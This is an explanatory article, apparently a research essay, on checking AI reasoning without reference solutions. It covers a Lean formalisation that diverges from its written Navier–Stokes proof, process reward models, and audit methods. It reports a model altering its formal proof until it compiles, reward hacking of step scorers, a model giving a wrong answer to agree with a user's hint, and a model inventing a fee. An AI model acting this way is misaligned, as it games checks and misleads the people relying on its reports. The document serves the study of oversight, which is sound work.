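The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof comes from Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns a function F that is periodic in two variables. An operator N takes the rate of change of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function, averaging zero, whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m can be. Writing ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are

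- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄;
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both treat F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers. Each derivative of F with a known bound makes the short waves' contributions shrink faster by one power of the frequency. Taking m derivatives of N⁻¹F uses up m of these powers, and applying N⁻¹ uses up one more.

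| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F with a known bound | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Powers used up by m derivatives of N⁻¹F | m | m |
| Powers used up by undoing N | 1 | 1 |
| Powers left | 3 | 4 |

In two dimensions, the series converges if more than two powers are left, so three are enough and the written argument is not obviously wrong at this point. The weaker bound was also enough for the Lean proof, which compiled, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish the bound stated in the paper.

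The second mismatch is more fundamental. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the paper bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound can easily be converted into the other. For its bound, the paper cites a published result about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a longer argument based on derivatives. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

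Bastounis and colleagues also show GPT-6 Astra agreeing that both passages are mistranslated, but their prompts had already stated their concern, so the model's agreement adds little evidence. The Lean code is better evidence, and they print it beside the paper's formulas so readers can compare the two. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

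Hansen and his colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. In *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026), Hansen says that both versions may well be solutions. He and his colleagues want the written proof to go through the same peer review as any other.

Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, and Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, which needs only one correct proof. But if there are two, Lean checked a different proof from the one people are reading, so its check does not cover the written argument an auditor would examine.

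### How hard it is to translate faithfully

The mismatches probably occur because a model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and the kernel doesn't check the code against the written argument. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that one kind of faithful translation is impossible in general. Their argument extends the textbook example, in which a passage refers to a number that may not exist. Take a computable list of all the polynomials with integer coefficients in n and k other variables, where k is at least nine. For polynomial number e, the textbook defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. On their account, a faithful translator should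 translate the passage if nₑ exists and decline if it doesn't. It therefore has to decide whether

there is an n such that, for all x₁, …, xₖ, pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0.

No algorithm can decide this for every e, even with a device that solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Roughly speaking, the device could check one value of n at a time by determining whether a search for a solution would ever stop. But there are infinitely many values of n, and if every one has a solution, the search for an exception never ends.

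The question gets harder without limit as definitions alternate "there is" and "for all" more times. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that algorithms can solve by taking some fixed, finite number of limits.

The theorem applies only to a translator that must, for each passage of this kind, either translate it faithfully or declare that no translation is possible. It does not cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. A translator could also add "suppose that nₑ exists" to the Lean version as an explicit assumption, although this would change a text that takes the number's existence for granted. The theorem also does not explain what went wrong with Navier–Stokes, because whether Lemma 8.6 asks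 for four derivatives or five was not an undecidable question.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to check the English against both the Lean code and the original paper. A more modest remedy would be to write every numbered lemma of the paper as a Lean statement, have people compare each statement with the prose, and then require a proof of each. For Lemma 8.6, the model would have to prove the bound with four derivatives or report that it couldn't. A proof would confirm that the lemma is true, but not that the paper's written argument for it is valid. People would have to read the statements in a 166-page paper, which is laborious but possible, and the Lean kernel would check the proofs.

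### What a certified proof does not explain

Mathematicians' main complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof is that they have learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was not written for humans, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Both commented in September, two weeks after the release. NPR reported that mathematicians already believed the proof was technically correct.

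It took longer to establish which approach the proof follows. According to *Scientific American*'s reporting, as relayed by IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, the proof at first seemed to build on a method developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but by mid-October several groups of experts had concluded that the resemblance was probably superficial. The IT之家 article adds that OpenAI apparently did not fully understand its model's proof when it released it. An auditor who had used the Spanish method as a reference path would have compared the proof with the wrong solution. The kernel's check did not depend on identifying the method, and it established more about whether the theorem holds than a reference path could have.

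Formal rules don't help someone who wants to use a proof's ideas elsewhere. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in a statement of 11 September that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding, and that forgetting this could damage the subject. Bastounis and colleagues add that a certificate can do harm if people rely on it for the wrong thing. If mathematicians accepted an incorrect written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a different Lean proof had compiled, they would know that the hypothesis was true but be mistaken about why.

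Neither version of the Navier–Stokes proof shows how the agents found it. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on it, and OpenAI's staff steered them by passing useful ideas from one group to another. Published proofs normally omit false starts, and nobody considers that a flaw. But a certificate that a proof is valid is therefore not evidence that it reflects how the system reasoned, and an auditor who wanted to know that would have to start with the messages.

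Others are now trying to supply the missing explanations. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has posted a draft guide to the mathematics of Alpöge's proof. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code being released, other groups had AI agents writing accounts of what it does. The certificates do not cover these texts, so a reader can be sure that the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis proves the theorem but has to judge a prose account of it by following the argument.

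## Scoring a step by whether it leads to the right answer

Models write most of their traces in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel can't check, and they write far more than people can read. A process reward model, which is a language model trained further on labeled steps, scores the steps automatically. It takes the question and the trace so far and estimates how likely each new step is to be correct. Developers use the scores to choose between traces or as rewards in reinforcement learning. An auditor can use them too, but what the scores mean depends on where the labels came from.

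### Labels from people and labels from answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark the steps of a model's solutions to competition problems as good, neutral or bad. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that such labels can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning. A person marking a step has to recognise whether it follows, and in principle can do this without a reference path. Annotators often look only for the first error, because later steps are hard to classify. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ProcessBench* (2024) that if a trace finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may obey every rule but use the wrong number.

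Human labels are expensive, so many developers use rollouts instead. A program cuts the trace off after a step, has a model complete it N times, and compares the final answers with the answer key. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual scores. If aₖ is the final answer of rollout k and a* is the right answer, then

- the soft score is (1/N) Σₖ 1[aₖ = a*], where 1[aₖ = a*] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't;
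- the hard score is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.

If three of eight rollouts reach the right answer, the soft score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard score is 1. The program can compute both scores from the rollouts and the right answer, without a known path to that answer.

A hard score can count a step as correct even if only one rollout in eight succeeded. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that stricter thresholds produced worse scorers. A valid step is still valid if the model usually makes mistakes later. But the hard score can still mislead. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which six of a trace's nine steps each had a soft score of 0.0625, or one success in 16 rollouts, and all six counted as correct. The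 paper's method gives such traces less weight because a single success may be luck.

### What a rollout score measures

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Rollouts supply labels for a value model. Some developers openly define a step's quality in this second sense. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the trace so far.

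Striking out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but leaves the right answer, 1/4. The model only has to report that answer in a rollout from that point, so the step scores 1. The same operation on 16/65 leaves 1/5, which is wrong, and would score about 0 unless the model noticed the mistake.

A valid step can score near 0 if it begins a route that the model can rarely finish. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, all eight rollouts will fail about 85 per cent of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), and the hard score will then mark the step as wrong. If a stronger model finishes the same route half the time, all eight of its rollouts will fail only once in 256 times. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the step. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues object that labels from one model's rollouts may not suit steps written by another. Valid steps on unusual routes are probably the most likely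 to be marked wrong, because a model is likely to have seen fewer examples of how to finish them.

Some methods reward progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one that adds to the rollout score a measure of how much the step improved a second model's chance of success. This helps distinguish a step that achieves something from one that is merely part of an easy problem. But if the second model reduced 16/64 correctly 90% of the time before the deletion and 100% of the time after it, the method would still credit the deletion with an improvement of 0.1.

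The difficulty of the question can distort scores in another way. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict partway through a trace whether its final answer would be right. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a correct trace gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over four models was 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the test, when the traces came from different questions, but only 0.51 to 0.55 when they came from the same question. The probes had apparently learned mostly which questions were easy. They are much simpler than process reward models, and their labels described whole traces, but any scorer whose labels come from final answers may have the same problem. This matters for auditing because an auditor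 usually wants to compare different ways of answering one question.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with right answers contain a flawed step. Their benchmark, ProcessBench, has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models, and about half of the solutions reach the right answer. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. People can in principle label steps without a known correct path, and the experts didn't have to solve the problems. But even they found the labeling hard on olympiad problems and hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

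Zhang and colleagues later tested step scorers on the solutions that had right answers but flawed steps. The table compares three scorers of the same size, built on the same family of models. One was trained on rollout labels from the public dataset Math-Shepherd, and another on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To label the third scorer's training data, they used both rollouts and a language-model judge, and kept a solution only when both placed its first error at the same step.

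| Problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Errors located, rollout labels | Errors located, human labels | Errors located, combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| MATH (competition level) | 18.8% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 68.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 4.3% | 31.7% | 48.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 1.2% | 28.2% | 56.0% |

The GSM8K row is based on only seven flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on rollout labels missed nearly all the errors, as one would expect if the labels had taught it to accept any step that led to the right answer.

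The share of flawed solutions needs careful interpretation. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, so some flawed solutions contain no false or invalid step. They also discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because the experts couldn't agree, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

More recent evidence points the other way for easier problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning was "extremely low" for every model it tested on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, mismatches were common, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26.1 per cent. Gemini also checked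 the MATH-500 solutions against a reference, and may have missed errors that experts would have found. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning when it is hard to guess.

Zhang and colleagues also compared scorers on two tests that treat flawed solutions differently. On ProcessBench, the scorer must find the first error in flawed solutions and approve correct ones, and the F1 score combines its accuracy on both kinds of solution. In best-of-8, the scorer picks one of eight solutions to a problem and is judged only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

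| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in best-of-8 are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2 per cent, higher than all three scorers. But the reversal makes sense, because a scorer does worse in best-of-8 when it rejects a right answer for its flawed steps. Developers who tune a scorer on that test may be training it to judge answers rather than steps. Zhang and colleagues found that four published scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of responses.

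Rollout labels can also make a scorer reject correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on rollout labels in the table above approved only 41.3 per cent of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3 per cent for the scorer trained on human labels. The Math-Shepherd scorer, by contrast, approved 93.8 per cent of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 7.4 per cent of the flawed ones.

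### Whether newer scorers have closed the gap

Models trained only to reach right answers have become better at finding errors than models trained to score steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to find the first error in the ProcessBench solutions. The two models got F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7 without training on step labels. The best dedicated scorer, Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model, got 78.3.

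Like the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested, these models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82 per cent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69 per cent when it couldn't, calculated from Feng and colleagues' counts. The weaker Qwen2.5-32B judged 73 and 31 per cent correctly. Part of the difference may be because solutions to harder problems are harder to mark. More recent models can solve many more of these problems and probably judge them better, but an auditor can learn little from that about how they judge problems they can't solve.

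*Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It contains leading models' responses to recent open-ended mathematics problems, and people spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps. Many open-source verifiers did worse on it than the larger proprietary models.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that dedicated scorers still often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, whether they output a number directly or write a critique first. The paper attributes this partly to the training data. If the first error in a solution is at step seven, the solution supplies six correct steps and one incorrect step as examples, so training biases the scorer toward rating steps as correct.

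*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to obtain step labels without anyone supplying them. A model reads a whole trace, labels each step as valid or invalid, and says whether the trace is correct. Only the overall verdict affects its reward. The model is meant to learn to check the steps because doing so helps it reach the right verdict. But if the verdict depends only on the final answer, the model has no reason to mark striking out the sixes as invalid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) improved detection of right answers with flawed reasoning by scoring the whole solution against a rubric for the problem. This targets the flawed reasoning, but the scorer needs to know more about the problem than its answer.

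There is less evidence about unusual but valid routes. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly found an error in 19 per cent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, and Zhang and colleagues' largest scorer did so in 21 per cent. ProcessBench doesn't record which solutions take unusual routes, so we can't tell from these figures whether models wrongly reject such routes more often. To find out, researchers could collect several valid solutions to each problem, rank them by how often models produce them, and compare the rejection rates.

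### DeepSeek's objections to step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. For reasoning problems it used rules that rewarded right answers and the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons DeepSeek gave:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
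2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
3. A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model under training learns to earn high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the scorer to keep up also complicates the work.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason for avoiding a value model. As traces get longer, a model is more likely to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial trace predicts the final result less reliably. Rollouts estimate the same thing, so they have the same problem. As models get better at correcting themselves, rollout scores become less informative about whether a step was valid. Suppose a model strikes out the sixes in 16/65, notices that 1/5 is wrong, and starts again. If it recovers in every rollout, the invalid deletion gets a score of 1.

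Later work has partly answered these objections. To define steps, Zheng and colleagues had a language model split the ProcessBench solutions again at logical breaks, because some models had started a new paragraph for every line and others had rarely started one. This is good enough for auditing a finished trace, but during training a model can exploit the way steps are defined. In *Logs of PURE*, the training records of a method called PURE, a model learned to write fewer and much longer steps, until its whole answer was a single step. This happened when rewards were calculated in a way that favoured answers with few steps.

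*Stop Summation* (2025) introduced PURE in reply to the objection about reward hacking. It attributes the problem to the usual practice of adding up the rewards for all the remaining steps. For example, a solution with two steps that score 0.9 each has a total of 1.8. Adding a bad step that scores 0.1 raises the total to 1.9, so the model gains by writing it. PURE instead uses the lowest score, which the bad step reduces from 0.9 to 0.1. A model then can't make up for a bad step with many good ones, although it can still gain from a bad step that the scorer mistakes for a good one.

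Other results support DeepSeek. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports testing many kinds of process reward on three model sizes and two datasets and finding none that worked. A plausible reward for linear algebra differed greatly from one for logical inference. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model trained on step rewards alone often wrote traces that contradicted themselves, although the individual steps looked plausible. Adding a reward for the right answer reduced the most serious errors.

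When a solution is wrong, developers can also penalise only the thoughts directly responsible for the error, as the method in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does. The method does not penalise exploratory thoughts that did not contribute to the answer, since they may have been the start of a good idea.

The objection about reward hacking applies mainly to training. A model that was never trained against a scorer has had no opportunity to learn that scorer's weaknesses, so an auditor can use it with less risk. Judging an intermediate step is difficult in both training and auditing, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it has become less difficult on problems the judge can solve. DeepSeek-R1 judged steps better than the models built for that purpose, even though DeepSeek trained it without step rewards.

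### When nobody knows the answer either

Without an answer key, a program can't count how many rollouts succeed, so a common substitute is the majority answer. The program has the model answer the question many times, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and scores each step by how often rollouts from that step reach it. This needs neither a known correct path nor a known answer, but it measures agreement with the model's usual answer rather than correctness.

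Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The majority answer was right for 96.7 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 44.4 per cent of OlympiadBench questions. For another 15.2 per cent of the OlympiadBench questions, the majority answer was wrong but at least one of the eight was right. On those questions, scoring steps by whether they lead to the majority answer would tend to reward steps towards the wrong answer and penalise steps towards the right one.

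More samples don't help when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model is given 16/65, which is already in lowest terms, and strikes out the sixes 70 per cent of the time, otherwise leaving the fraction alone. The majority of nine answers would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 would almost always be wrong. The invalid deletion would then get a high score, while the valid observation that 16 and 65 have no common factor would score near 0. Voting removes errors that vary between samples but reinforces those that most samples share. Using a different model for the rollouts helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

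A developer could instead train a scorer on questions with known answers or human labels and use it on questions without them. The human labels that Zhang and colleagues used covered only MATH problems, but the scorer trained on them did better on olympiad problems than scorers trained on rollout labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2*'s verifier also learned from human judgements and then marked proofs without reference solutions. In PURE's records, a model trained with a scorer on 8,000 problems, of which only 800 had known answers, averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics tests. The average was 50.9 per cent when all 8,000 had answers and 48.3 per cent when only 80 did. Single runs can vary by a few points, so the first two results may not really differ, but they suggest that developers don't need an answer for every problem.

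It is much riskier to let a model score its own solutions to problems at the limit of its ability. When Feng and colleagues had models choose among their own solutions this way, accuracy improved overall, particularly with many samples. On difficult problems, however, fewer than 10 per cent of the solutions that a model approved were correct.

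## Checking a trace against itself and against related questions

A model's approval of its own solution means little if the model can't solve the problem, but it may still be able to answer narrower questions about the reasoning. Someone who couldn't diagnose a patient might notice that nothing in a doctor's notes supports the conclusion, or that the doctor reached a different conclusion when the same symptoms were listed in another order. These checks are reference-free because they use neither a reference path nor a known answer. An auditor can test whether earlier statements support each new one, whether the answers to related questions agree, and whether the model still gives the same answer after the evidence for it is removed.

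### Tracing each statement back to the question

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, published a method in July that turns a trace into a graph of support relations and searches it for statements without support. It has four steps:

1. A program splits the trace into segments at punctuation marks. The question, or the notes on a patient's case, counts as the first segment.
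2. For each later segment, a language model considers every earlier segment, and every pair of earlier segments, as possible support. It sees only the proposed support and the segment itself, and chooses one of four labels. "Entailment" means that the support establishes the segment, "implied" that it makes the segment plausible, "neutral" that it does too little, and "contradiction" that the two can't both be true.
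3. The program discards the neutral relations and keeps contradictions as evidence against a segment. It also drops an implied relation if the nearest supporting segment is three or more places back, because distant statements often share only a topic.
4. The program then works backwards from each segment. One set of supporting segments is enough, but every member of that set needs support of its own, and so on back to the question.

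If the search reaches the question, the segment is "supported". If the program finds possible support but can't trace all of it back to the question, the segment is "unsupported". A segment with no possible support is an "orphan". The labelling takes a lot of work, since a trace with ten segments after the question has 220 relations to consider.

In the trace that halves 16/64 four times, each fraction follows from the one before, so the program can trace 1/4 back to the question. In the trace that deletes the sixes, the deletion should be an orphan, because nothing in the question justifies it. But 1/4 could still pass, because it does equal 16/64 and the labelling model could correctly decide that the question entails the answer. The search establishes that a statement has support somewhere earlier in the text, but the model may have given different support for it.

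The search also treats uncertain relations as certain. If a chain had ten implied relations, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all ten would hold only about 35 per cent of the time, but the program would still mark the chain's last statement as supported.

Kohli and colleagues validated the method against human judgements. They used 100 mathematics problems from *Hard2Verify*, whose steps people had already labelled, and built a medical test called UroReason from 40 real cases in paediatric urology. A small Qwen model recommended the next clinical step for each case and explained why. Two physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience, then labelled the 305 segments of these explanations. They marked 160 correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain, a label that covered vague and partly true statements. Kohli and colleagues counted both incorrect and uncertain segments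 as problematic.

The table shows the medical results when a model judged the segments directly, and when the same model only labelled relations for the graph.

| Model | Correct segments accepted, direct | Problematic segments flagged, direct | Correct segments accepted, graph | Problematic segments flagged, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 20.7% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.5% | 10.3% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
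| Gemma 4 | 98.8% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 4.1% | 59.4% | 51.0% |

Kohli and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two rates as a balanced score, which rises from between 0.08 and 0.37 with direct judging to between 0.55 and 0.58 with the graph. They conclude that the graph is more reliable, but most of the improvement comes from flagging more segments, with only a modest gain, if any, in telling good segments from bad. A checker that accepted half of the segments at random would score 0.5, while one that accepted 95 per cent at random would score about 0.1. GPT-OSS-120B classified 58 per cent of the segments correctly with the graph and 60 per cent when judging directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, classified 67 per cent correctly and had a balanced score of 0.56. The graph is still useful if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary review,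 as it may in medicine.

On the mathematics problems, the graph had a lower balanced score than direct judging for the two GPT-OSS models and a higher one for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-30B. Orphaned and unsupported segments were about equally common in the mathematical traces, at 26 to 32 per cent and 23 to 33 per cent respectively. In the medical traces, 38 to 46 per cent of segments were orphaned and only 6 to 10 per cent were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues explain that mathematical traces tend to fail partway through a derivation, whereas medical ones introduce plausible claims without connecting them to the case.

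One medical trace concerns a patient with a recent episode of testicular pain, a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The trace ends by recommending no further imaging, which the physicians marked as wrong because the patient needs a yearly ultrasound. The program found possible support for the trace's recommendation, but all of it depended on orphaned or unsupported statements. The program also labelled as orphaned two statements that the physicians accepted, and passed an explanation that they considered too vague. Kohli and colleagues stress that the labels describe a trace's coherence and don't establish whether its claims are true. If the labelling model passes a false premise early in the trace, statements that follow from it can pass too.

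### Checking an agent against what its tools returned

An auditor has more evidence when a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, because the tools' results come from outside the model. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) introduces TRACE, a method for evaluating tool-using agents without a reference path. An agent can often reach the same result through many sequences of tool calls, and writing them all down would take too much work.

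TRACE keeps an "evidence bank". At step t it adds an entry eₜ = (aₜ, iₜ, oₜ), where aₜ is the action, iₜ the input to the tool and oₜ what the tool returned. A language model uses the bank to judge whether the agent worked efficiently and whether it made things up. Suppose an agent looks up the populations of two towns and then states the population of a third. No entry in the bank could have supplied the third figure, so the judge has reason to suspect that the agent invented it. *Beyond the Final Answer* reports that giving the judge this structured record works better for measuring efficiency and invention than giving it the whole dialogue.

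TRACE's developers tested it on a dataset they built of varied and flawed tool-use records, each labeled for several aspects of performance. They report that TRACE scores these records accurately even with a small open model as the judge. However, the method doesn't check whether the tools' results are correct. If a search engine returns an outdated population figure, an agent that repeats it makes a false statement that the evidence supports.

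### An auditor that never sees the answer

A judge who knows the right answer may be too forgiving of the steps that led to it. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, therefore keep their auditor, a language model from a different family to the one under audit, blind to the correct answer. It gives the trace a score between 0 and 1 on each of four criteria:

- whether the conclusion follows from the steps;
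- whether there is evidence for every claim;
- whether the trace considers alternatives;
- whether the evidence suits the causal question.

A trace fails the last criterion if, for example, it uses a correlation between two things to conclude what would happen if somebody changed one of them. If the combined score is below a target of 0.8, the auditor criticises the trace and the model tries again.

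Chang and Geng first tested the method on 500 school mathematics problems for each model. They added a confident but wrong hint to each problem to see whether the model would give up a correct answer to agree with the user. In one trace, Llama 3.3 worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45.

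| Model | Accuracy without a hint | With a wrong hint | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

The auditor recovered much of the lost accuracy without knowing any answers, although Chang and Geng needed the answer key to measure this. The improvement may not all come from checking the steps. In the Llama example, the auditor also told the model to recheck its answer "without prioritizing external hints", and every hint in the test was wrong. Chang and Geng compared the audited answers with single attempts, so they can't separate the effect of checking the steps from the effect of telling the model to distrust the hint.

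The tone of the audit also affected accuracy. In a problem about selling a house, a polite auditor praised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct calculation of $9,500 but suggested that the hint of $11,403 might mean it had missed a setup fee. The model then added a nonexistent setup fee and changed its answer to $11,403. Compared with no audit, polite audits slightly lowered this model's accuracy, to 94.4 per cent.

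Results were poorer on 1,000 cases that required causal judgement, each containing a trap such as a hidden common cause. In the most demanding version of the audit, the auditor named the kind of trap and the model had to draw a causal diagram before concluding. This raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8.0, but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.2. The auditor detected between 77 and 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, and about half of the detected errors remained after revision. Criticism also made models abandon correct answers much more often in causal cases (30.1 per cent) than in mathematics (2.1 per cent).

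In 51 causal cases, no version of the audit corrected any model. The models responded to the criticism with well-structured arguments that clearly identified the variables but reached the same mistaken conclusion. Chang and Geng regard this as a limit on what checking the steps can achieve, since an auditor that looks for conflicts between a derivation and its conclusion finds none when both are wrong in the same way.

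The choice of judge can also change the result. When GPT-4o evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to criticism, Claude appeared to abandon 17.1 per cent of its correct answers, and criticism seemed to help overall. When the stronger GPT-5.2 evaluated the same responses, the figure was 33.3 per cent and criticism seemed to do harm. The models tested are now old, but the difference between the judges' results is a reason to use more than one judge in any such audit.

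### A proposed score for right answers with wrong steps

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) try to detect right answers with invalid derivations when no answer key is available. In their example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The trace calculates 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "adjustment" of $5, and correctly reports a profit of $15.

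Their score combines four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- P, whether the steps appear valid to a verifier, with extra weight on the worst step;
- S, whether the trace supports the answer, including whether the answer changes as expected when someone alters an important step;
- C, how far the model's answers agree when it attempts the problem 16 times;
- D, how similar the traces that reach the most common answer are.

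The overall score is a weighted geometric mean,

score = 100 × P^a × S^b × C^c × D^d,

where the weights a, b, c and d add up to 1. A trace can't make up for one very bad measurement with three good ones. With equal weights, three measurements of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give a score of 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70.

For the second measurement, the altered step must change exactly one claim and nothing else, and the auditor must record how the answer should change before querying the model. A trace gets no score if fewer than two alterations meet these conditions. Shukla and colleagues calculate that if each proposed alteration independently had a 55 per cent chance of qualifying, 42.5 per cent of traces would go without a score with three proposals per trace, and 13.1 per cent with five.

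Suppose a model always reduces 16/64 by deleting the sixes. Its 16 answers and traces agree, so C and D are high. If it really uses the deletion, changing that step also changes the answer, so S is fairly high. The score then depends mostly on whether the verifier flags the deletion as invalid. A second model that sometimes halves and sometimes divides by 16 would get a lower D even though all its traces are valid. Shukla and colleagues accept that different proofs can support the same answer, and say that a stability measure has to allow for this.

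They have not yet reported results. They plan to have mathematically qualified annotators label 2,400 responses to school and competition problems, with at least two people checking each response. They will use some of these labels to set the weights and thresholds, so even a score that needs no reference when it runs depends on people first judging what valid reasoning looks like. The full method would also use an estimated 12 to 25 times as many tokens as answering the question once.

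### Testing a program without knowing its output

Software engineers have long faced a similar difficulty, called the oracle problem. Testing a program usually requires a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Engineers often don't have one, because people write many programs to calculate things that nobody knows. Elaine Weyuker examined the problem in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*.

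In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs for related inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains the idea with a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of a large number still knows that the program must give the same result for its negative. The rule that connects the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. Once someone has written down the relation, a program can check it on any number of inputs without having the correct answer for any of them.

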